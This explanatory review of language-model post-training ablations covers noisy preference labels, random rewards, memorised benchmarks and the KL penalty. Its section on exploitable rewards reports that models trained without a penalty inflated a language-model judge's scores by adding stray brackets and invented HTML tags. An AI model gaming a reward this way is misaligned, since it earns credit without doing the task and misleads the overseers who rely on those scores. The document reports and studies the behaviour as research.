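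$$\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, an 80% preference appears in the data as 68%. Detecting the preference takes more data, but the majority still favors the same answer until half the labels are wrong. Beyond that, the model learns the opposite preference. Systematic errors, such as a bias toward long answers, do not cancel out as random ones do.

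In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used a simple setting to test the effect of which answer in a pair is labeled as preferred. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with DPO on pairs of answers that differed in their number of bold section headings. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 headings per answer.

| Headings in preferred answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings after training |
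|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

Pairs with no difference in headings had almost no effect, although random rewards do improve some models in other kinds of training. Reversing the labels reversed the result. The first row also shows how DPO differs from imitation. Fine-tuning on the answers with three headings lowered the count to 4.4, closer to the three in the examples, whereas the model trained with DPO learned to use more headings and kept adding them until nearly every word was a heading.

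The effect on general ability was much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model, and its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 63.2. Both changes were in the expected direction, but differences this small could come from variation between runs.

### Pairs of weak answers

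Geng and colleagues then removed the strong models that usually supply preference data. The original data for Tülu 3 covers 271,000 prompts. Models with up to 72 billion parameters wrote many of the answers, and GPT-4o scored them for about $10,000. The team kept the prompts but had Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct write every preferred answer and the 1.5B version write every rejected one. They labeled the pairs by model size alone, without judging the answers.

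DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu 3 8B SFT model's score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs gave 62.9, so the size rule's disagreement with GPT-4o on nearly a fifth of the labels did not visibly lower the score.

The 3B model is weak on average (57.5) but not on every benchmark. On MATH it scored 63.1, about twice the student's 31.2, so the student's gain there may have come from a stronger teacher. IFEval gives clearer evidence that a weaker teacher can improve a student, because the student rose from 71.3 to 78.6 although the teacher scored only 64.0. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models raised the student's average to 59.3, although the better of those two teachers averaged only 45.8.

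Geng and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on how closely it points along the correct direction $\theta^*$. Let the two teachers be unit vectors $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, with alignments $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ to $\theta^*$. Preference training pushes the student along $\theta_c-\theta_r$, and

$$(\theta_c-\theta_r)\cdot\theta^*=\alpha_c-\alpha_r$$

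This is positive whenever the preferred teacher is the better one, even if both are poor. The rest of the push is error, but with many dimensions that error is mostly unrelated to the student's own mistakes. The student can therefore improve for a while before the error builds up.

A quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers does not always improve the student. Performance rose as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer a 72B model's answers to those of a 32B or 14B model made it worse. In those runs, DPO lowered the probability of both answers, which Geng and colleagues suspect is especially harmful when both are much better than the student's own.

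The information that human or GPT-4o labels would have supplied came instead from the knowledge that larger models in a family are generally better, and from the post-training of the Qwen models. Both models in each pair were already assistants, and the larger one was better. The student had also been through SFT on answers from people and stronger models. The experiment shows that this stage doesn't need strong judges, but using pairs from two base models would be a harder test of whether it needs preference information.

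### Labels and rewards from other models

The most common replacement for human labels is labels from a language model. Ivison and colleagues compared the two using sets from AlpacaFarm, a research collection with both human and GPT-4 labels. The model they trained averaged 56.8 before training, 56.2 after training on the human labels, and 56.9 after training on GPT-4's. This is weak evidence that the source of the labels doesn't matter, because neither set changed the score much and the GPT-4 set had twice as many pairs. UltraFeedback, which has model-generated ratings, beat the best human-labelled set by 61.0 to 58.1, but its prompts and answers also differ. A cleaner comparison, within UltraFeedback, tested two ways of rating answers. Averaging separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness gave 61.0, and using a single overall rating gave 60.3.

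GPT-4 was trained with RLHF, so its judgments reflect the choices of OpenAI's labelers. Using such a model as a judge avoids the cost of new labels but still depends on old ones. To show that human preferences are dispensable, a team would need a judge that had never been trained on them.

An existing reward model can bring preferences back in the same way. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's open recipe for post-training GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model. The last of its eight stages is RLHF without new human labels. This stage uses 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF but not the accompanying answers or labels. The model writes its own answers, the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scores them, and GRPO trains the model on those scores, with a penalty on long answers.

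The stage raised the win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a judged chat benchmark, from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on its creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. Although the labels were discarded, the reward model had learned similar preferences from other data. When Chang and colleagues used it to score the original HH-RLHF answers, those that people had preferred averaged −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41.

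On HelpSteer3, a more varied set of prompts, however, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, because the reward model scored those prompts unreliably. Chang and colleagues also found the reward model unsuitable for prompts with complex constraints or tool use.

Bhaskar and colleagues showed how much a reward model can contribute in runs that skipped SFT. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 7,500 user prompts, with no example answers and only a short template to set up a conversation. With ordinary RLHF, its average on three chat benchmarks rose from −28.4 to 9.8 (one of them has a scale that starts at −100). Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which came from a far larger pipeline, averaged 10.1. The new model scored well below Instruct on a test of general knowledge, at 55.2 against 70.0. Anything about good chat answers that the base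 model had not already learned had to come from the reward model, which had been trained on human preferences.

### Generalisation and diversity

Dropping both the reward model and the preference labels leaves only SFT. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with RLHF on models built from LLaMA 7B. It also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. This keeps the reward model but drops the reinforcement learning.

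In one experiment, models were trained to summarise Reddit posts and tested on both Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-4 judged RLHF better than SFT on both, but all the methods lost about the same amount of quality in moving from posts to news, so RLHF raised quality without improving generalisation. Best-of-16, which uses the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, did better still. For this task, the reward model could therefore replace reinforcement learning entirely, though the model has to write 16 answers each time. In a second experiment, on following instructions, RLHF beat best-of-16. It also lost much less quality than SFT on requests with several dependent steps, which were least like the training data.

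Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were far more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, and a stronger KL penalty did not restore the variety. RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Win rates and average accuracy do not measure this loss of variety, because they grade answers one at a time. A model that gives the same good answer 16 times scores as well as one that gives 16 different good answers, though the second is more useful for writing stories or searching for a rare solution. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity for the instruction-following models, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

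Later studies attribute part of SFT's poor generalisation to its training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks when the training prompts were varied and the examples included worked reasoning. Models trained on fixed prompts had tied their behaviour to the exact wording. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) shows theoretically that, in a very simple model, SFT generalises to new mixtures of problem-solving methods if each method is common enough in the training data. Neither result concerns open-ended chat, where the reward comes from human preferences, so the advantage that Kirk and colleagues found on multi-step requests may still hold.

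Diversity is also lost outside RLHF. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) studies mathematics with automatically checked rewards and finds that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a model's answers much more than SFT did, though both reduced it. The model trained with reinforcement learning also had more problems it never solved in repeated attempts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, separates variety in the next token from variety in whole answers and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

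Too much SFT can have a similar effect. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares a moderately fine-tuned model with one trained until it had almost memorised its examples. The entropy of the model's word choices fell from 0.184 to 0.024. Single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose slightly from 15.2% to 15.8%, but the share solved in at least one of several attempts fell from 30.5% to 27.0%.

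## Why do random rewards improve some models and not others?

In 2025, researchers rewarded a model's answers by coin toss and found that it improved nearly as much as with correct rewards. Unlike feedback from a language model that replaces human labelers, a coin toss contains no information about which answers are better.

### The spurious-rewards experiment

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. They used GRPO on mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers to each. Each run used a different rule for giving an answer a reward of 1 or 0. They tested the model on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

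| An answer earns a reward if it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| is correct | 29.1 |
| matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| matches that answer, using only problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| wins a coin toss | 21.4 |
| puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The coin toss is the strongest test of the five. Even a reward for wrong answers contains some information, because a wrong answer can come from mostly sound work. A coin toss removes that information and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. The coin-toss run suggests that knowing which answers were correct added only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained in this training stage. Someone who only deleted the stage would see the full 29.1-point loss and might credit all of it to the correct rewards.

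GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so if most rewarded answers are right, most penalised ones are too. The gain therefore does not come from rewarding mostly right answers. Shao and colleagues also varied the chance of a reward, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points at 70%, 50%, 30% and even 0.1%. At zero, all answers earned the same reward and the model did not change.

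The effect depended heavily on the model. Random rewards barely helped the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models or made them worse, and the OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

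### A low starting score

Part of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards comes from how the team tested the untrained model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowers the base model's accuracy on MATH-500. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that reinforcement learning should at least beat a base model given a standard prompt with worked examples. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* gives a disputed baseline of 64.3% instead of 49.4%. From that higher baseline, random rewards added 6.5 points and correct rewards added 14.2, so information about correctness would account for more than half of the gain from correct rewards, instead of about a quarter.

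Shao and colleagues themselves found that the model was very sensitive to prompts. Their blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. A prompt alone can therefore give this model most of the gain it got from random rewards. But the low score under the default prompt does not explain how training on random rewards could recover the lost accuracy, or why it failed to help Llama.

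### Habits that training can amplify

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes code and predicts its output without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

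Other experiments suggest that the habit helps cause the gains. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but the same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The SFT version of OLMo 2 7B already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were right, compared with 40% of the rest, so strengthening its habit would not help. Code explains only part of the gains, however. When answers containing Python were given no reward, rewarding the boxed format no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers still did.

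The habit explains which behaviour grew, but not why coin tosses made it grow. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. Let $R$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the usual limit of 20%, the average effect of random rewards on the token is

$$\text{average update}\;\propto\;\begin{cases}+\nabla R & \text{if } R<0.8\\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8\le R\le 1.2\\ -\nabla R & \text{if } R>1.2\end{cases}$$

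where $\nabla R$ is the change in the model's parameters that makes the token more likely. Between the limits, random rewards and penalties cancel out. Above 1.2, clipping blocks further rewards but not penalties, so the token is on average pushed back down. Below 0.8, it blocks penalties but not rewards, so the push is upward. A token that starts with a probability of 85% can never reach the upper limit, which would be 102%, so it receives only the upward push. A token that starts at 2% meets the downward push as soon as it passes 2.4%. Over many updates, this favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

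When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Some runs without clipping still reached high accuracy, depending on the random seed, so clipping is not necessary for every gain. The researchers left the exact mechanism open in the original paper. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they name clipping as the explanation and add that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

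Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They derive a limit on its effect and conclude that it supplies no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. In their account, clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, but this alone does not make them more accurate.

### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the MATH-500 test during pretraining, so they gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could reproduce the rest word for word.

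| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. General mathematical skill doesn't easily explain why Qwen's ability to complete problems disappears on the two newer tests.

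To test random rewards without this contamination, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length and held back 300 for testing. Correct rewards, which gave partial credit for close answers, steadily improved its performance, which eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems.

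The completion test is strong evidence that Qwen memorised much of MATH-500. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that memory explains the gains, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy on familiar problems when they changed the numbers, which memorised answers cannot explain. Memory and clipping can also both contribute to the gains. Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping strengthens memorised answers because the model already gives them a high probability.

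If Qwen had memorised the answers, why did it score only 49.4% before training? In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation inside the network. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to give wrong answers, it assigned more probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but less to the full text of the problems and answers. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. By copying internal signals from the trained model into the base model, the researchers traced the recall of answers to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower accuracy on the memorised tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers. This suggests that the training made stored answers easier to retrieve.

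Qwen also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, which it had not memorised. It improved on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and Yan and colleagues tentatively attribute this to better formatting or to abilities the model already had.

### Model strength

Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers, as well as in Qwen-Math. They conclude that contamination cannot be the full explanation and propose that the model's strength matters. A strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards seldom go to wrong answers. If a fair coin decides whether to reward each of 16 answers, a model that gets 14 right will have one wrong answer rewarded on average, while a model that gets 4 right will have six.

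Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by holding the answers fixed. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to newly generated school arithmetic problems, and the team assigned rewards to the answers at random. They then trained both checkpoints on each set with the same rewards, repeating every combination of checkpoint and answer set 16 times.

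| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Midtraining | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Midtraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Midtraining checkpoint | Midtraining | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The midtraining checkpoint gained more from both sets. Both checkpoints were rewarded for the same number of wrong answers, so that number cannot explain the difference. Memorisation is also an unlikely cause, since the test problems were new.

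Individual runs vary a lot around these averages. In the second row, the run that reached 80% gained 66.5 of the 72 points that the 16 runs gained in total. The other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. The last row is stronger evidence, because its average gain would be almost 12 points even without its best run.

Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to test what a checkpoint can learn without being told which answers are right. When the checkpoints generated their own answers during this training, the effect depended on how much training they had already had. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Five billion tokens into midtraining, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points, with most of the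 gain coming from four of the eight runs. This may be because midtraining data often includes worked reasoning.

The effect of random rewards was unstable in the last stage. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three of them. The result from a single checkpoint may therefore be weak evidence about the rest of its model family. This may partly explain why Shao and colleagues found almost no benefit for OLMo 2, although they also used harder problems.

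### How the prompts change the result

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. Random rewards still raised a later midtraining checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems when the prompts kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, which cued the kind of answer to write. Without the instruction, the checkpoint's accuracy never exceeded 23%.

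Random rewards can harm a model when the training prompts are more varied. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems and reproduced the earlier gains. When they used 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations instead, the model barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

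The SFT version of OLMo 3 did worse with random rewards. When it was trained on 10,000 mixed prompts, its scores for mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following all collapsed after about 400 steps. With 100 mathematics problems, GSM8K accuracy fell from 86% to about 32%, but MMLU fell only from about 65% to 62% and IFEval from about 79% to 77%. Clay and colleagues conclude that a narrow set of prompts strengthens the model's existing tendencies in one subject, for better or worse, while a broad set weakens its abilities in general. However, the sets also differed in size, so the model saw each of the 100 problems far more often. The fall from 86% also suggests that being good at such problems beforehand is not enough for a model to improve with random rewards.

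### Testing on more than one base model

The result of an ablation on a single base model depends as much on that model as on the ingredient being tested. A team that studied only Qwen2.5-Math-7B could conclude that correct rewards are nearly dispensable, but would find them essential if it studied only OLMo 2 7B. Together, the results suggest that on MATH-500, information about correctness is partly redundant with what Qwen learned in pretraining.

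The effect of less extreme changes to the reward also depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, and 75.9% with no reversals. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

Changing the base model is therefore a way to test for redundancy with little compute, because an existing model from another family may already lack the suspected substitute. Each of Shao and colleagues' training runs took about 192 GPU-hours (24 hours on eight GPUs), far less than pretraining a new model would take.

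If removing the ingredient matters much more on the second model, the first probably contains a substitute. The comparison does not identify the substitute, because model families differ in their data, architecture and starting ability. Neighbouring checkpoints of one model differ less, but a team should test several, given the instability that Mao and colleagues found. If removing the ingredient has little effect on either model, both may contain the same substitute. Qwen3-8B would be a poor check on results from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because Yan and colleagues found that both had memorised the same kind of test material. A model with different pretraining data and a test newer than both models would be more informative.

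### Beyond mathematics

Random rewards can also help with other tasks that have checkable answers. Mao and colleagues found similar patterns on Python programming and on questions about invented facts. A model may already have a working method for such tasks but use it only some of the time, so training the model to use it more often raises the score.

Helpfulness and harmlessness differ from mathematics because a base model's strongest habit may be to continue a question with more questions, or to comply with a harmful request. If random rewards mainly strengthen existing habits, they should make such a model less helpful or less safe, while a model that already refuses most harmful requests might refuse more. This is a prediction from the mathematics results, and testing it would require measuring refusals and open-ended answers after training on random rewards.

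The limited evidence on general behaviour gives little reason to expect random rewards to improve it. In Clay and colleagues' experiments, instruction following fell slightly after training on mathematics prompts and collapsed after training on mixed ones. In Geng and colleagues' DPO experiment with section headings, uninformative pairs of answers had almost no effect, but the pairs were fixed, whereas in RLHF the model learns from new answers it generates itself.

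## What is lost when the KL penalty is dropped?

The KL penalty discourages a model from moving away from its SFT version. The InstructGPT team added it to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Many newer recipes, including DAPO, leave it out. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual argument that a model naturally moves away from its starting point as it learns long reasoning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also omit the penalty when a fixed rule checks the answers, while the Kimi team keeps it for stability.

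### Ablations with little effect

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of answers changes as training pursues a reward model's score. Enough human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. Its "gold" scores decided which answer in each pair was better, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those decisions. PPO then trained a language model to raise the proxy score. The gold score rose at first and later fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model, the gold score followed

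$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given proxy. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and training beyond that point makes the answers worse.

The team then varied the weight of the KL penalty. At any given distance from the SFT model, the gold score was the same whatever the weight, including zero, although the penalty raised the proxy score. A penalised run settled at a shorter distance, with the same gold score as an unpenalised run stopped there. The penalty was therefore redundant with early stopping in this experiment, although a real developer has no gold score and would need fresh human judgments to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

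*Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) removed the penalty from GRPO training of Qwen3 1.7B on mathematics problems, where a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it, compared with 41.5% before training. With two other reward designs, removing the penalty raised the average by 0.2 points in one case and lowered it by 0.8 in the other. The results have no error bars, and differences this small could easily be noise.

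The penalty that Han and colleagues removed was also tiny. At its weight of 0.001, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.0023 points. The formula for the best possible model, which also underlies DPO, multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, which here is $e^{1000}$ for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones. The best possible model is therefore practically the starting model restricted to its correct answers. Without the penalty, every mix of correct answers is equally good, so a weak penalty only breaks the tie in favour of the mix closest to the starting model.

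A penalty can do even less than its weight suggests. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines common ways of coding it. The simplest estimate is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probabilities, averaged over sampled answers. If a programmer adds this estimate directly to the loss, the computed gradient includes how training changes the logarithm but not how it changes which answers the model samples. The penalty's gradient then averages to zero. Suppose the model gives answer A with probability $p$ and answer B with probability $1-p$. Raising $p$ changes $\log p$ at the rate $1/p$ and $\log(1-p)$ at the rate $-1/(1-p)$. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, these rates add up to $1-1=0$.

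The gradient of this version averages out to zero, so it adds noise without restraining the model, and it made training unstable at several penalty weights. GRPO's usual version avoids this cancellation, but its gradient still points in a somewhat wrong direction. Subtracting the simple estimate from the reward gives the intended gradient, and models trained that way did better on both the training task and other tasks. The result of ablating the penalty therefore also depends on how the team implemented it.

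### What else keeps the model close

The runs without a KL penalty in these studies still had other restraints on how far the model moved. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO, which uses clipping as GRPO does, contains an implicit penalty for moving away from a recent version of the model, which also slows drift from the SFT model. In their runs, the implicit penalty seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit one, and they do not know why.

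A low learning rate and a short run also limit how far the model drifts from its starting point. Han and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth and stopped after 500 steps. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run half as long would end with about a quarter of the divergence.

On-policy training, in which the model learns from answers it has just generated, also restrains how far the model moves from its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with SFT for some models and GRPO without a KL penalty for others. They tried dozens of settings for each method, then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. The GRPO models learned the new tasks with almost no loss on these benchmarks, whereas the SFT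 models got worse on them as they improved on the new tasks. They conclude that, among the many ways to solve a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards the one closest to the starting model.

They illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits but only has to get odd or even right. Suppose that, for an image of an even digit, it answers "4" with probability 40%, "8" with 10%, and some odd digit with 50%. Keeping only the rewarded answers, in their original proportions, gives 80% for "4" and 20% for "8". The KL divergence of this result from the starting model is $\log 2$, or 0.69. SFT imitates whatever labels it receives, so if they are all "8", the divergence is $\log 10$, or 2.30. Both networks are now always right, but the second has moved much further from the starting model.

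Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards and under certain conditions on the model, on-policy training without a KL penalty converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting model. A weak KL penalty selects the same solution, so in theory on-policy training can make the penalty redundant for such rewards.

In the digit experiment, the distance the network moved on the digit task closely predicted how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing ($R^2=0.96$). SFT on labels chosen to keep the network as close as possible to where it started caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so staying close protected against forgetting even without reinforcement learning. Distance predicted forgetting less well in language models ($R^2=0.71$).

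### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which one the samples come from. Forward KL averages over the target's answers, so it is large when the model rarely gives an answer that the target often gives. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers and is large in the opposite case, when the model often gives an answer that the target rarely gives. In the invented example below, the target splits its probability almost evenly between answers A and B.

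| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | | |
| Model that mostly answers A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Model that spreads its answers | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The model that spreads its answers has the lower forward KL because it covers both A and B, while the model that mostly answers A has the lower reverse KL because it rarely gives the bad answer C.

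SFT minimises forward KL, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL to the best possible model. The example suggests that reinforcement learning should forget more, since reverse KL tolerates the loss of a whole answer. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found that it forgets less in language models, and used a simulation to explain why. The simulation's target had two bell-shaped humps, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. The model also had two humps, one near the old knowledge and one some way from the new task.

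In the two-hump model, minimising reverse KL moved the second hump towards the new task and left the first almost unchanged. Minimising forward KL stretched the second hump and took probability from the first, which lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old knowledge. With only one hump, reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL (0.70 against 0.64). Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting in the two-hump model when the new task was further away. On-policy training therefore protects old abilities only if the model has a separate hump fairly close to the new task.

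Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models using GRPO with and without the KL penalty, and measured both what the models learned and what they forgot. When they included the penalty, they gave it a weight of 0.05, fifty times Han and colleagues' value. Removing it left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

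Changing the source of the answers affected forgetting much more than dropping the KL penalty did. Llama 3.1 8B lost 38.5 points on other tasks after SFT on general-knowledge questions with answers from a larger model. GRPO caused no such loss and improved performance on the questions slightly more than SFT did. SFT on the model's own correct answers also caused severe forgetting when the model generated them all before training. Generating new answers before each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

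These results suggest that on-policy data and the KL penalty are substitutes, and that on-policy data is more effective. But showing redundancy requires four scores, and the comparison lacks the one for SFT with a KL penalty. Asynchronous training, which uses answers from older copies of the model, provides some evidence that the two are substitutes. Shah and colleagues found that the penalty can stabilise such training, as one would expect if it partly replaces answers from the current model.

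Distance from the starting model also predicts forgetting imperfectly. The correlation between the two was only 0.52 across Chen and colleagues' smaller models. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on general-knowledge questions, SFT on its own answers moved it less than SFT on a larger model's answers (a distance of 39 against 48) but caused a bigger loss on other tasks (34.6 points against 28.9).

### Rewards that a model can exploit

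The proof in *RL's Razor* assumes that the reward is correct. To test what happens when it is not, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K with two kinds of reward. One was a fixed rule that checked the final answer. The other was a score from 1 to 5, given by a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could see the correct answer. They also tried gradient regularization, which steers training away from narrow peaks where a small change in the model greatly changes its reward.

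| Reward | Model size | No restraint added | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the fixed rule, dropping the penalty did no harm and even helped the smaller model. With the judge, dropping it ruined the larger model, which had started at 37.5%. In runs without the penalty, Ackermann and colleagues saw models add extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to give undeservedly high scores. The 1.5B results come from single runs, but a gap of 54 points is far larger than the usual variation. Every run used on-policy training, so it did not replace the penalty here.

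The KL penalty also helped with learned reward models. On AlpacaFarm, it raised win rates from 12.8% to 16.9% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% for one with 1.5 billion, and from 44.2% to 52.8% for one with 3 billion. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, so early stopping did not replace the penalty as it had for Gao and colleagues. One possible reason is that Ackermann's team updated the model only once per batch of answers, so clipping had no effect. PPO's implicit penalty may have restrained the model in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, but neither study tested this.

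Gradient regularization outperformed the KL penalty in all these comparisons, even though it does not directly keep the model close to its starting point. A developer therefore needs some protection against an exploitable reward, but that protection does not have to be the KL penalty.

### Long runs and a moving reference

In very long runs, a fixed reference model can slow learning. *Scaling Up RL* describes about 16,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The KL penalty had a weight of just 0.0001, but as the model moved away from its reference, the penalty could dominate the loss and slow further learning. The NVIDIA team replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model whenever progress stalled or scores fell. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on a set of programming problems dropped sharply. Resetting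 restored progress, but it also cleared the optimizer's memory of earlier updates, so the new reference may not be the only cause of the recovery.

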